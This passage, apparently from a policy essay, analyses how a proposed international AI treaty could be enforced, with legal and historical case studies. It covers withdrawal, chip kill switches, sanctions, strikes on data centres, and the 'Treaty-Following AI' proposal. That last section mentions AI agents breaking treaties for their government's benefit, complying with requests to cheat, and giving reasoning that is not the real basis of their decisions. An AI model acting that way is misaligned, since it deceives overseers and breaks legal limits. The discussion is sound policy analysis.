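Scher and colleagues suggest stronger physical barriers. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. All new chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or the parties could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if their owner left the agreement. These measures would work without a vote after a country left, but each creates a new danger. For example, China might use its switch during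 a crisis over Taiwan, or a host country might seize a data centre for its own purposes.

### Easy exit or hard exit

Helfer and others argue that an exit clause works like insurance, because a government will accept deeper obligations if it knows it can leave a treaty that turns out badly. In 1995 President Clinton used this argument for the nuclear test ban, saying he would be prepared to withdraw if the United States could no longer certify a critical type of warhead without testing it. The Senate still rejected the treaty, so the promise of an exit can't overcome every objection. Open withdrawal is also better than secret cheating, because it warns the other parties and may start a negotiation, as North Korea's first withdrawal notice did.

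The argument for making withdrawal difficult is that members make sacrifices they can't easily reverse. A country that has closed its AI laboratories for ten years could be far behind a rival that leaves with its chips and researchers intact. If members expect such a withdrawal, they may secretly prepare for it, and the treaty could fail before anyone gives notice. But a clause that is too harsh may stop countries from joining, and their chips would then never be inspected under the treaty.

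Which argument is stronger depends on how fast a departing state could cause harm. Let *N* be the notice period, *B* the time the state then needs to build the forbidden system, and *R* the time the others need to respond. They have enough warning if:

*N* + *B* > *R*

North Korea first tested a bomb almost four years after leaving, so the short notice period was not the main problem. Nobody knows *B* for superintelligence. A longer notice period would increase *N*, while removing the chips would increase *B* for a state that couldn't replace them. A treaty can therefore let a government leave for almost any reason but require it to give up the dangerous equipment.

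Nuclear suppliers already use a version of this rule. American law requires most countries that buy US nuclear equipment to accept inspections of it for as long as they keep it, even if the supply agreement ends. The United States can also demand the equipment back if the buyer tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged all suppliers to ask for similar rights. Such rights would have helped little against North Korea, because it built its main plutonium reactor itself.

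The method suits AI chips better because most countries import them. Suppliers could lease chips to members and keep the right to recover them, or sell them under a separate inspection agreement that continued after the buyer left the main treaty. A departing government might still refuse to give up the chips, but it would have trouble replacing them when they wore out. Trained models are harder to recover because inspectors can't prove that a government has deleted its last copy, whereas they can count the chips in a warehouse.

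## Responding to a breach: disputes, sanctions and force

A government that wants a forbidden weapon may find it easier to stay in the treaty and cheat than to give notice and leave. The other parties then have to establish that it is cheating, agree on a response and carry it out before the weapon is ready.

### From a question to the Security Council

Most disputes begin with consultation and rarely reach a court. The NPT has no clause on disputes. Two parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both consent. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement provides for arbitration but exempts the board's findings on diversion, so an accused state can't delay a finding by demanding a tribunal.

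If talks fail, a governing body decides whether the state has complied. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can tell a state to correct a problem by a deadline. If the state doesn't, the conference of all parties can suspend the state's rights under the treaty. It can also recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and must take the gravest cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The IAEA's board can cut off technical help and report a state to the Security Council, but it can't impose trade sanctions.

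Only the UN Security Council can authorize force against a state or order every UN member to impose sanctions on it. Either decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States). The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself.

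| Response | Who decides under existing rules | Who decides in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Any party | Any party |
| Finding of a breach | OPCW council or IAEA board, by vote | Council, by consensus |
| Loss of treaty rights | Conference of the parties, for chemical weapons | Not among the listed measures |
| Binding UN sanctions | Security Council, subject to veto | Security Council, subject to veto |
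| Sanctions by individual states | Each state, within its other treaty duties | Each state; the council can also call for them |
| Force | Security Council, or a state in self-defence | Any party, with review afterwards |

### Suspension and countermeasures

The other parties can also respond by suspending their own performance. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows this only after a *material* breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A late report on a few chips would be unlikely to qualify. A state that wants to suspend performance must normally notify the others and wait three months, except in cases of special urgency.

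A *countermeasure* is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state comply with obligations it has broken, such as freezing that state's assets. It doesn't have to involve the treaty that was broken. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles require the injured state to ask for compliance first, keep its response proportionate, choose reversible measures where possible and stop once the breach ends. Countermeasures may not involve force. A government can usually cut aid or refuse visas lawfully even when there has been no breach.

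The Danube dams case shows how easily a state can misjudge its response to a breach. Hungary declared in May 1992 that its treaty with Czechoslovakia had ended, while Czechoslovakia was still building works to divert the river. The diversion began that October. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that the diversion was a breach but the construction was not, so Hungary had acted too early. Slovakia, which took over the dispute after Czechoslovakia split up, claimed that the diversion was a lawful countermeasure to Hungary's earlier breaches. The court rejected that claim because taking most of the river's water was disproportionate.

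An AI treaty that banned only the finished system would create the same difficulty, since other states would have no legal right to respond to the preparations. The MIRI draft avoids some of this by making an undeclared chip cluster a breach in itself. But if the other parties responded to a breach by suspending the treaty, they too would be free to train dangerous systems. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets a treaty set its own rules on breach, so an AI treaty could allow parties to suspend trade or information sharing while keeping the ban on superintelligence in force for everyone. Articles XI and XII of the MIRI draft have no such rule.

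### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American attack. On 21 August 2013 its forces killed more than 1,400 people with poison gas near Damascus, according to Anadolu Agency. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. The Security Council approved the plan on 27 September, and the convention took effect for Syria on 14 October, according to TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria's rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*.

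Syria declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. The OPCW (2026) reports that the chemicals removed from the country in 2014 have all been destroyed, but these were only the ones Syria had declared. According to AP (2026), the organization has reason to believe there were about 100 more sites.

The Security Council had promised to impose measures if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again. When attacks continued, it set up a joint team with the OPCW in 2015 to identify those responsible. The team blamed the government for several attacks, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. That November, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

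No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a veto at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24 to let OPCW staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks. Two years later OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria failed to do so.

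In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the council and to hold office in the organization. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Russia and China voted against the suspension but couldn't block it. No member had ever received this penalty, and it came four years after the attacks. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic". Syria still had all its duties under the convention, and its government, which was fighting for survival, could manage without these rights.

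Some governments also used force. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase in April 2017, and a year later it attacked chemical weapons sites together with Britain and France. The Security Council had authorized neither operation. Britain claimed a right to intervene to relieve humanitarian suffering, which most governments don't recognize. But when Russia asked the Security Council to condemn the 2018 strikes, only three of its fifteen members voted in favour.

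The fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 finally opened the hidden sites. The new government let inspectors in and handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. That August its teams confirmed that 42 bombs had been destroyed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

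The 2021 decision kept Syria's rights suspended until the OPCW's head reported that Syria had completed every required step. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) instead let the Executive Council restore them in view of "any progress made", and specified that this set no precedent. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (2026), the council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar and 66 other states.

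The suspension didn't make Assad comply, but it gave his successors an incentive to cooperate. Late cooperation is of some use with chemical weapons, because inspectors can still find and destroy the stock years later. It would be of little use against a superintelligence if a single system is as dangerous as the MIRI draft assumes.

### Iran

Iran's case went further because, for a time, the permanent members of the Security Council agreed. The IAEA's board reported Iran in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear work. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain activities and imposed sanctions when it refused. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme and the Council suspended the sanctions.

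Under the "snapback" clause of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, if a participant complained of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so none could block the sanctions alone. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then went far beyond the deal's limits. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025. A resolution to continue the suspension got only four votes, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China deny that snapback was valid, which weakens the sanctions because both trade with Iran.

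By then Israel and the United States had used force. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities, and Israel began bombing the next day. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. It told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, while the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls the strikes illegal.

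The IAEA stopped its checks when the bombing started and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June, according to an agency report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, although the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, insisted that a state can't suspend safeguards. In Cairo that September, he and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures, but Iran cancelled them on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed another resolution against it. *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*, published by Al-Manar, a Lebanese broadcaster close to Iran, describes a second round of American and Israeli attacks in February 2026.

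On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia and China voted against, so the Arms Control Association expects no action. Inspectors have returned to the Bushehr power reactor but not to the bombed sites. Iran is believed to have about 440 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade, and the agency can't verify what has happened to it. In November Iran maintained that full inspections must wait until the American military threat ends, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). American forces struck an Iranian missile site that month.

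The strikes damaged Iran's plants, and their supporters can argue that this delayed a bomb. But the strikes also left the agency unable to monitor the material that matters most. Similarly, UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998 just before American and British bombing and didn't return for almost four years.

### Five days to explain

Article XI of the MIRI draft lets any party raise a concern about another. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too long.

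The arithmetic supports them. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could reach the draft's absolute limit of 10^24 FLOP before the first reply was due. In five days at full speed, its chips could perform:

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 432,000 ≈ 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An immediate order to stop would help more than a shorter deadline. At declared sites, the technical body can already have chips switched off if it can't verify their use. Article XI could require chips to be switched off at any site named in a credible complaint until the accused had explained. A rival might make false complaints to interrupt legal work, so the clause would need a time limit and perhaps compensation.

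If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaining party can ask the council to help. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. The article sets no standard of proof, provides no appeal and doesn't bar an accused council member from taking part in the decision. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States and China can each block any finding against themselves.

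Scher and colleagues liken this list to Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. That article gives these powers to the conference, where every party has a vote, although they attribute them to the Executive Council. The difference was decisive in Syria's case, because 87 governments could outvote Syria's allies. The MIRI draft has no conference that could do this.

### "Protective Actions"

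Article XII of the MIRI draft goes beyond anything in the NPT or the Chemical Weapons Convention. It allows a party to take "Protective Actions" against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that the target is developing superintelligence or is about to try. These actions can include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on the hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort after measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

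The article also bars the attacker from seizing territory or trying to change the government, and requires it to publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions for stopping. It must stop when the agreement's technical authorities certify that the activity has ceased, or when the dangerous equipment has been surrendered or destroyed. Other parties may not retaliate against a measured action.

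Any party can attack without prior approval if it decides that its evidence is credible, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. So China could veto an inspection of its own suspected data centre but not an American decision to bomb it, which is surely the wrong way round. The United States could also veto a council finding that its strike was unnecessary.

The requirement to try other measures first doesn't apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A government that believes a rival is about to finish a superintelligence will always think the situation is urgent. Attackers must reduce harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war are stricter. They forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive, and they protect civilian buildings unless these contribute effectively to military action. Many commercial data centres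 wouldn't contribute in that way, and a treaty between some states can't remove their protection.

The version in *Article XII* on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It* provides for slightly better review, because the council must report to a conference of the parties. It is also less finished, and uses two different names for the body that certifies the end of the threat.

### The ban on force

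Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. The main exceptions are action authorized by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 and says self-defence against superintelligence "may require pre-emptive actions".

Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence can begin. Some read Article 51 literally and require an attack to have started. Others accept force against an imminent attack and cite US secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote after a British raid in 1837 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In its 2002 security strategy, the Bush administration claimed a wider right to act even if the time and place of an attack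 were uncertain. Few governments accepted this. A UN panel concluded in 2004 that a state facing a more distant threat must go to the Security Council.

Governments have responded inconsistently to strikes on suspected weapons facilities. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which it said would produce weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. When Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, hardly any government protested. Their silence may reflect sympathy for the result more than agreement that the strike was legal.

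A defender of Article XII could argue that imminence should depend on when the last chance to act comes. Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government lawyer, proposed in 2012 that states consider the scale of a threatened attack, its probability and whether they are likely to have another chance to prevent it. If a superintelligence couldn't be stopped once it existed, the last chance would come during training.

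This deals with timing but not with the requirement of an armed attack. A company that trains a model to cure diseases isn't attacking anyone, and neither is the government that lets it. The danger Scher and colleagues describe comes from losing control of the system. Article 51 was written for armed attacks, and extending it to dangerous accidents would let states bomb each other over risky biology laboratories or badly run reactors. International law has a separate plea of necessity for grave and imminent danger, but that plea can't excuse breaking a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states can't contract out of it.

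Consent is a more promising argument for strikes on parties. A state can lawfully invite foreign forces onto its territory, and the African Union's founding treaty lets the organization intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. By ratifying the MIRI draft, a government would arguably have agreed in advance to a limited strike. But it would almost certainly object at the time of the strike, and many lawyers think that consent must still exist then. States outside the agreement would never have consented. The draft describes them as acting "in violation" of its articles, although a treaty can't bind them.

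If Article XII conflicts with the Charter, Article 103 of the Charter gives priority to a state's Charter obligations, so the promise not to retaliate would give an attacker little legal protection. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. The International Law Commission includes the ban on aggression among these norms, though lawyers dispute whether every unlawful use of force is covered. Article 44 doesn't allow the conflicting clause to be separated from the rest in such a case, so an unlawful Article XII could also void the chip register and the training limits.

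A court would probably avoid this by reading Article XII as allowing only force that the Charter already permits. The treaty would remain valid, but the article would give parties no new right to attack. Drafters could make that reading certain by adding one sentence: "Nothing in this Agreement authorizes the threat or use of force contrary to the Charter of the United Nations."

The parties could also ask the Security Council to authorize force in defined circumstances. Article 103 of the UN Charter, which gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties, would then support the agreement. The United States and China, which would already support the agreement, would need to persuade Britain, France and Russia not to use their vetoes. Russia would be wary because it believes NATO abused the Council's 2011 authorization to protect civilians in Libya by helping to overthrow the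 government.

### Whether to write force into the treaty

Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves with or without a treaty provision. They would rather limit the threat and make it explicit, so that governments know what to expect. They hope the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade states to wait for a ruling before acting. MIRI adds that the agreement's purpose is to avoid war by offering inspections, dispute settlement and orderly withdrawal as alternatives.

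The first part of the reply is hard to dispute, since Israel and the United States attacked Iran without any treaty clause that allowed it. A duty to publish targets and stopping conditions might also make a limited strike less likely to be mistaken for the start of an invasion. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are weaker as evidence that such strikes are lawful. The Charter powers they mention belong to the Security Council, not to individual states. Their other examples, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes, show what powerful states have been willing to do.

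Permitting force in the treaty text could also make its use more common. A government looking for a pretext could cite "credible evidence" of secret AI work, much as the United States and Britain in 2003 cited weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Smaller countries might refuse to join an agreement under which a hostile neighbour could bomb them. After a strike, the target would have strong reason to expel inspectors and hide its remaining chips. Bombing a data centre would also leave intact any copy of a trained model already moved elsewhere.

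### When the violator has a veto

These measures are weakest against the United States and China. Either country can block a finding by the agreement's council or a resolution of the UN Security Council. Other states can impose sanctions on their own, but few could afford to cut off trade with either country for long. The only other option is to threaten military force against a nuclear power.

Whether that threat is believable depends on what the attacker thinks of the danger. Let *p* be the chance that the forbidden project causes a catastrophe, *s* the chance that a strike would prevent it, and *w* the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war. If the catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the war, attacking looks worthwhile when:

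10 × *s* × *p* > *w*

If a strike would work half the time, a government that put *p* at 10 per cent would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war, while one that put it at 1 per cent would accept no more than 5 per cent. A violator could easily ignore the second government's threat to strike. The first government's threat might deter a violator, but that government might also start a nuclear war over a danger it had overestimated.

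The parties could borrow the snapback clause from the Iran deal. Thirty days after either council member formally complained about the other, all parties would have to stop selling chips and chip-making equipment to the accused, unless the complainant agreed to lift the measure. The accused couldn't veto this, so an unfounded complaint could badly damage its economy. But a country with large stocks of chips could finish a training run long before the sales ban hurt it.

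## What the record shows about compliance

Governments obey most of the treaties they join. This is weaker evidence that treaties work than it seems, because governments mostly join treaties they already meant to obey. For example, President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The United States has complied with that ban, but the treaty is not the reason it gave up the weapons.

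### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

A state is in *compliance* with a treaty if its conduct matches the treaty's rules. A treaty has *effectiveness* if it changes what states do or reduces the problem that led them to write it. *Depth of cooperation* is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

How well states comply with a treaty can differ from how much the treaty achieves. No state is known to have broken the 1971 treaty against putting nuclear weapons on the seabed, but no government seriously planned to put them there. A government that promises to halve its emissions and cuts them by 40 per cent is in breach, though the treaty may have achieved a great deal.

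A high rate of compliance can be misleading, because many members might have complied without the treaty. Suppose 60 of 100 states already avoid some harmful practice. Fifty of them join a treaty against it, along with 10 of the 40 states that still do it, and joining persuades 4 of those 10 to stop. Now 54 of the 60 members comply (90 per cent), compared with 10 of the 40 outsiders (25 per cent), a gap of 65 percentage points. But 50 of the members would have complied anyway, so the treaty raised compliance among its members by only 4 in 60, or about 7 percentage points.

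Researchers call this a selection effect, and they disagree about how to correct for it. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting foreign payments were less likely to restrict them. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of the difference came from which governments chose to accept the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had looked alike before some of them accepted the rule, and still found that accepting it had an effect. No method can fully settle the disagreement, because a government's private intentions don't appear in the data.

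### Help or punishment

In the 1990s Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. In their view, most breaches happen because the rules are unclear, because a government lacks the money, staff or control to carry them out, or because change takes longer than the treaty allows. They recommended reporting, discussion and technical help. They called the effort to write sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time", since governments rarely use them.

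In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that states generally comply with treaties under little enforcement, but reject the conclusion that enforcement is unimportant. They argue that states often comply because the treaties they have written require little of them. A more demanding treaty gives each member more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

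The argument can be put as a formula. Let *G* be what a government gains by cheating, *q* the chance that others find out, and *P* the cost of their response. Cheating pays if:

*G* > *q* × *P*

If *q* is one half, the punishment must be just over 2 for a shallow treaty with a *G* of 1 and just over 40 for a deep treaty with a *G* of 20.

Downs later reported a correlation of 0.74 (1 would be perfect) between depth and strength of enforcement in a set of environmental agreements. This shows that negotiators tend to add stronger enforcement to more demanding treaties, but not that the enforcement works. Depth is also hard to measure, because researchers have to guess what each state would have done without the treaty.

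Each side explains some breaches well. A poor country that never files its reports probably needs help more than punishment, but help would not have persuaded Syria to declare its hidden chemical weapons. The ozone treaty combined funding with the threat of trade bans, so both sides can cite its success as evidence.

A secret attempt to build superintelligence would be a deliberate breach, and the threat of punishment may not deter it. If the builder expects to control the system, *G* in the formula may be enormous and *P* may be close to zero, because nobody could punish the builder afterwards. If the builder expects the system to kill everyone, *G* is negative and no threat is needed to deter the builder. Enforcement therefore matters most against governments that think the danger is exaggerated.

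### The 2022 review

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) combined decades of statistical research in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine, yielding 199 estimates covering 53 treaties. Hoffman and colleagues rated two of the 82 as having a serious risk of bias.

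*International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016) sets out the plan for the review. Two reviewers would separately read each title and abstract, and pairs of reviewers would then read the full texts. A study would qualify if it quantitatively evaluated the effects of international law and took countries as its subjects. Pairs would also extract the data independently, and the lead researcher would settle any disagreement they could not resolve. The plan covered health and its social causes, defined broadly enough to include war, trade and human rights.

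The studies measured very different things, so the reviewers needed a common scale. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the reviewers converted the results to z-statistics. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. It shows how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large the effect is. With four times as much similar data, the same effect would have a z-statistic about twice as high.

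The table combines the results that Poirier and Hoffman describe with the counts of enforcement clauses that Yun gives in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*.

| Field | Treaties | With an enforcement clause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Intended effects |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect |

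Some results were unexpected. The world trade agreement known as GATT had one of the largest good effects, a fall in child labour. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful effects, including a rise in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic rewards, knowing they face few consequences for ignoring them.

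Outside trade and finance, the reviewers tested four features that negotiators can choose: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, was associated with better results. This weakly supports Downs over Chayes and Chayes, because only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had an enforcement clause. Both were environmental and may have worked better for other reasons. Trade treaties worked with or without such clauses, as Poirier told Nautilus in *Do international treaties work?* Governments that expect to break a treaty also have reason to avoid one that would punish them, so an enforcement clause can improve a treaty's results just by keeping those governments out.

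Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* reports that studies found the largest effects when they measured from signature, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from entry into force. Hoffman, who wrote the article, infers that negotiation itself changes how governments behave. It could equally be that governments sign once they have decided to change anyway. Either explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding on enforcement, because nobody can enforce a treaty before it enters into force.

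Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to do better. That somewhat supports starting an AI agreement with a small group, although governments that negotiate in small groups may already agree on more.

The review is a poor guide to arms control. It covers only treaties with more than two countries, which leaves out the American and Soviet missile agreements. None of its security treaties had an enforcement clause, so it can't show what such a clause would do. Its finding on oversight is weak evidence about inspections, because oversight can mean anything from a committee that reads reports to inspectors who live at a plant. It also measures average effects, whereas an arms treaty may depend on what one or two governments do.

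The arms treaties available for study are also unusual. Political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. If they are right, existing arms treaties mostly come from cases where monitoring was easiest. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement, but two environmental treaties are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

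### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspection system, but a party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council.

The Soviet Union was already expanding its biological weapons programme when it ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 as one of the treaty's three depositaries, with the United States and Britain. A network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

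In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a treaty breach, but several Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. One of them was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the Nixon administration to renounce biological weapons. The Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that traced the victims' movements and reported in 1994 that most of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

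Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991. They saw equipment for testing germs in the air and heard about work on smallpox, but their hosts denied making weapons. In 1992, seventeen years after ratification, Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued. Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

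The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. In 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a compromise text of about 200 pages. It provided for compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. In December American delegates proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year.

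The American objection had some merit, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same tanks, and a government can destroy a batch of germs before inspectors arrive and grow another afterwards. Supporters of the protocol replied that it could make cheating harder and riskier without catching every violation; a programme as large as Biopreparat, for example, would have had a great deal to hide.

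Since then the parties have relied on voluntary cooperation. They are supposed to exchange yearly reports, but many don't file them. The convention still has no inspectors, and only a handful of UN staff support it. In December 2022 the parties set up a working group to consider verification, among other subjects, and wanted it to finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Trump promised to lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

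Even modest additions to treaty obligations look difficult. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) argues that the Biological Weapons Convention and Security Council Resolution 1540 already provide a legal basis for making states screen orders for custom-made DNA, which a customer could use to build a dangerous virus, and that governments would only have to clarify this. But it expects consensus on new or wider obligations to be hard to reach in the current political climate.

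### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention has had inspectors since it took effect in 1997. Eight member states declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, of which Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. Inspectors checked the weapons against these declarations and monitored their destruction. The last declared American weapon was destroyed in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, which completed the destruction of all stockpiles members had declared by then.

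The Chemical Weapons Convention has led to the verified destruction of a larger stock of banned weapons than any other treaty, but the work took much longer than planned. The original deadline was April 2007, and the convention allowed an extension of at most five years. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, eleven years after the last permitted date. American communities objected to incinerators near their homes, and Russia lacked money until the United States, Germany and others helped pay for its destruction plants. Neither country seems to have stalled to keep a usable arsenal. Chayes and Chayes would have predicted delays of much this kind.

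Some of the destruction would have happened without the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1985, seven years before negotiators finished the convention, the US Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons, which were old and in some cases leaking. The convention later made that destruction an international duty.

The figure also covers only what governments declared. When Libya joined in 2004, it hid some of its mustard gas shells, which a new government declared in 2011. Syria also hid weapons, so at least two of the eight states with declared stockpiles did not declare everything. Less than six months after Russia destroyed the last of its declared stockpile, someone used a nerve agent in Salisbury. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never joined the convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

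### Why the comparison proves little

A ban with inspectors mostly succeeded and a ban without them failed badly, but the two treaties differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in compliance to inspectors.

The Soviet breach of the biological convention began during the Cold War, while the chemical convention took effect more than five years after the Soviet Union dissolved. A Soviet government willing to deceive the world in 1975 might also have deceived inspectors. By the 1990s, many generals regarded chemical weapons as dangerous to store and of little use against a well-equipped army. Chemical weapons are also easier to count than biological ones, since a military stockpile fills warehouses, whereas a seed culture fits in a freezer.

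Inspection is also partly a result of these differences. Governments accepted it for chemicals because inspectors had something to find and companies could protect most of their secrets. The United States thought neither was true for germs. Comparing the two treaties therefore can't separate the effect of inspection from the effect of the conditions that led governments to accept it.

Inspections also reveal breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed, so a well-inspected treaty might have more known violations than an uninspected one even if its members cheated less. To measure the difference inspections make, researchers would need many similar treaties, some with inspections and some without. The Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections may offer a better test, because only some members of the same treaty have accepted it. But members chose whether to accept it, so the two groups may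 differ in other ways.

Smaller pieces of evidence are more useful. The 1991 visits showed that foreign experts could find signs of a biological weapons programme in a few days, but those experts knew where to look because of Pasechnik.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes a way to get compliance without relying on punishment or help. Governments will increasingly use AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, for military, intelligence and economic work. A treaty-following agent would obey its government unless an order, or a step needed to carry it out, would violate a designated treaty.

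Before acting, the agent would check its goal and plan for possible breaches of the treaty. It would find the relevant clause, consider the plausible readings and, if the text was unclear, consult other international law or the rulings of an arbitration body. It would then estimate the chance that the action would breach the treaty, and refuse if that chance exceeded an acceptable level, which the treaty could define.

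The proposal responds to a danger that older treaties did not have to consider. An AI agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to law might break a treaty because it expects its government to benefit. Other states couldn't easily tell whether anyone had ordered the violation, and might assume that the government had. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, talk to journalists or worry about prosecution. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that such agents would be less likely to do any of these things, and they cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. A secret programme run mostly by agents might therefore never produce a defector like Pasechnik.

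If treaty-following worked, governments might accept less intrusive inspections, because the agents themselves would provide some of the assurance. A state ahead in AI could also make a more believable promise to share the benefits later.

The agents would have to be good at law. In one experiment that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, AI-written arguments entered anonymously in a leading international law competition received average to superior scores, though the judges found the arguments' legal analysis weaker than their organization. Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the right method for identifying a rule of customary law and then fail to use it, relying on unsuitable sources instead. So an agent's written reasoning might look sound without being the real basis for its decision.

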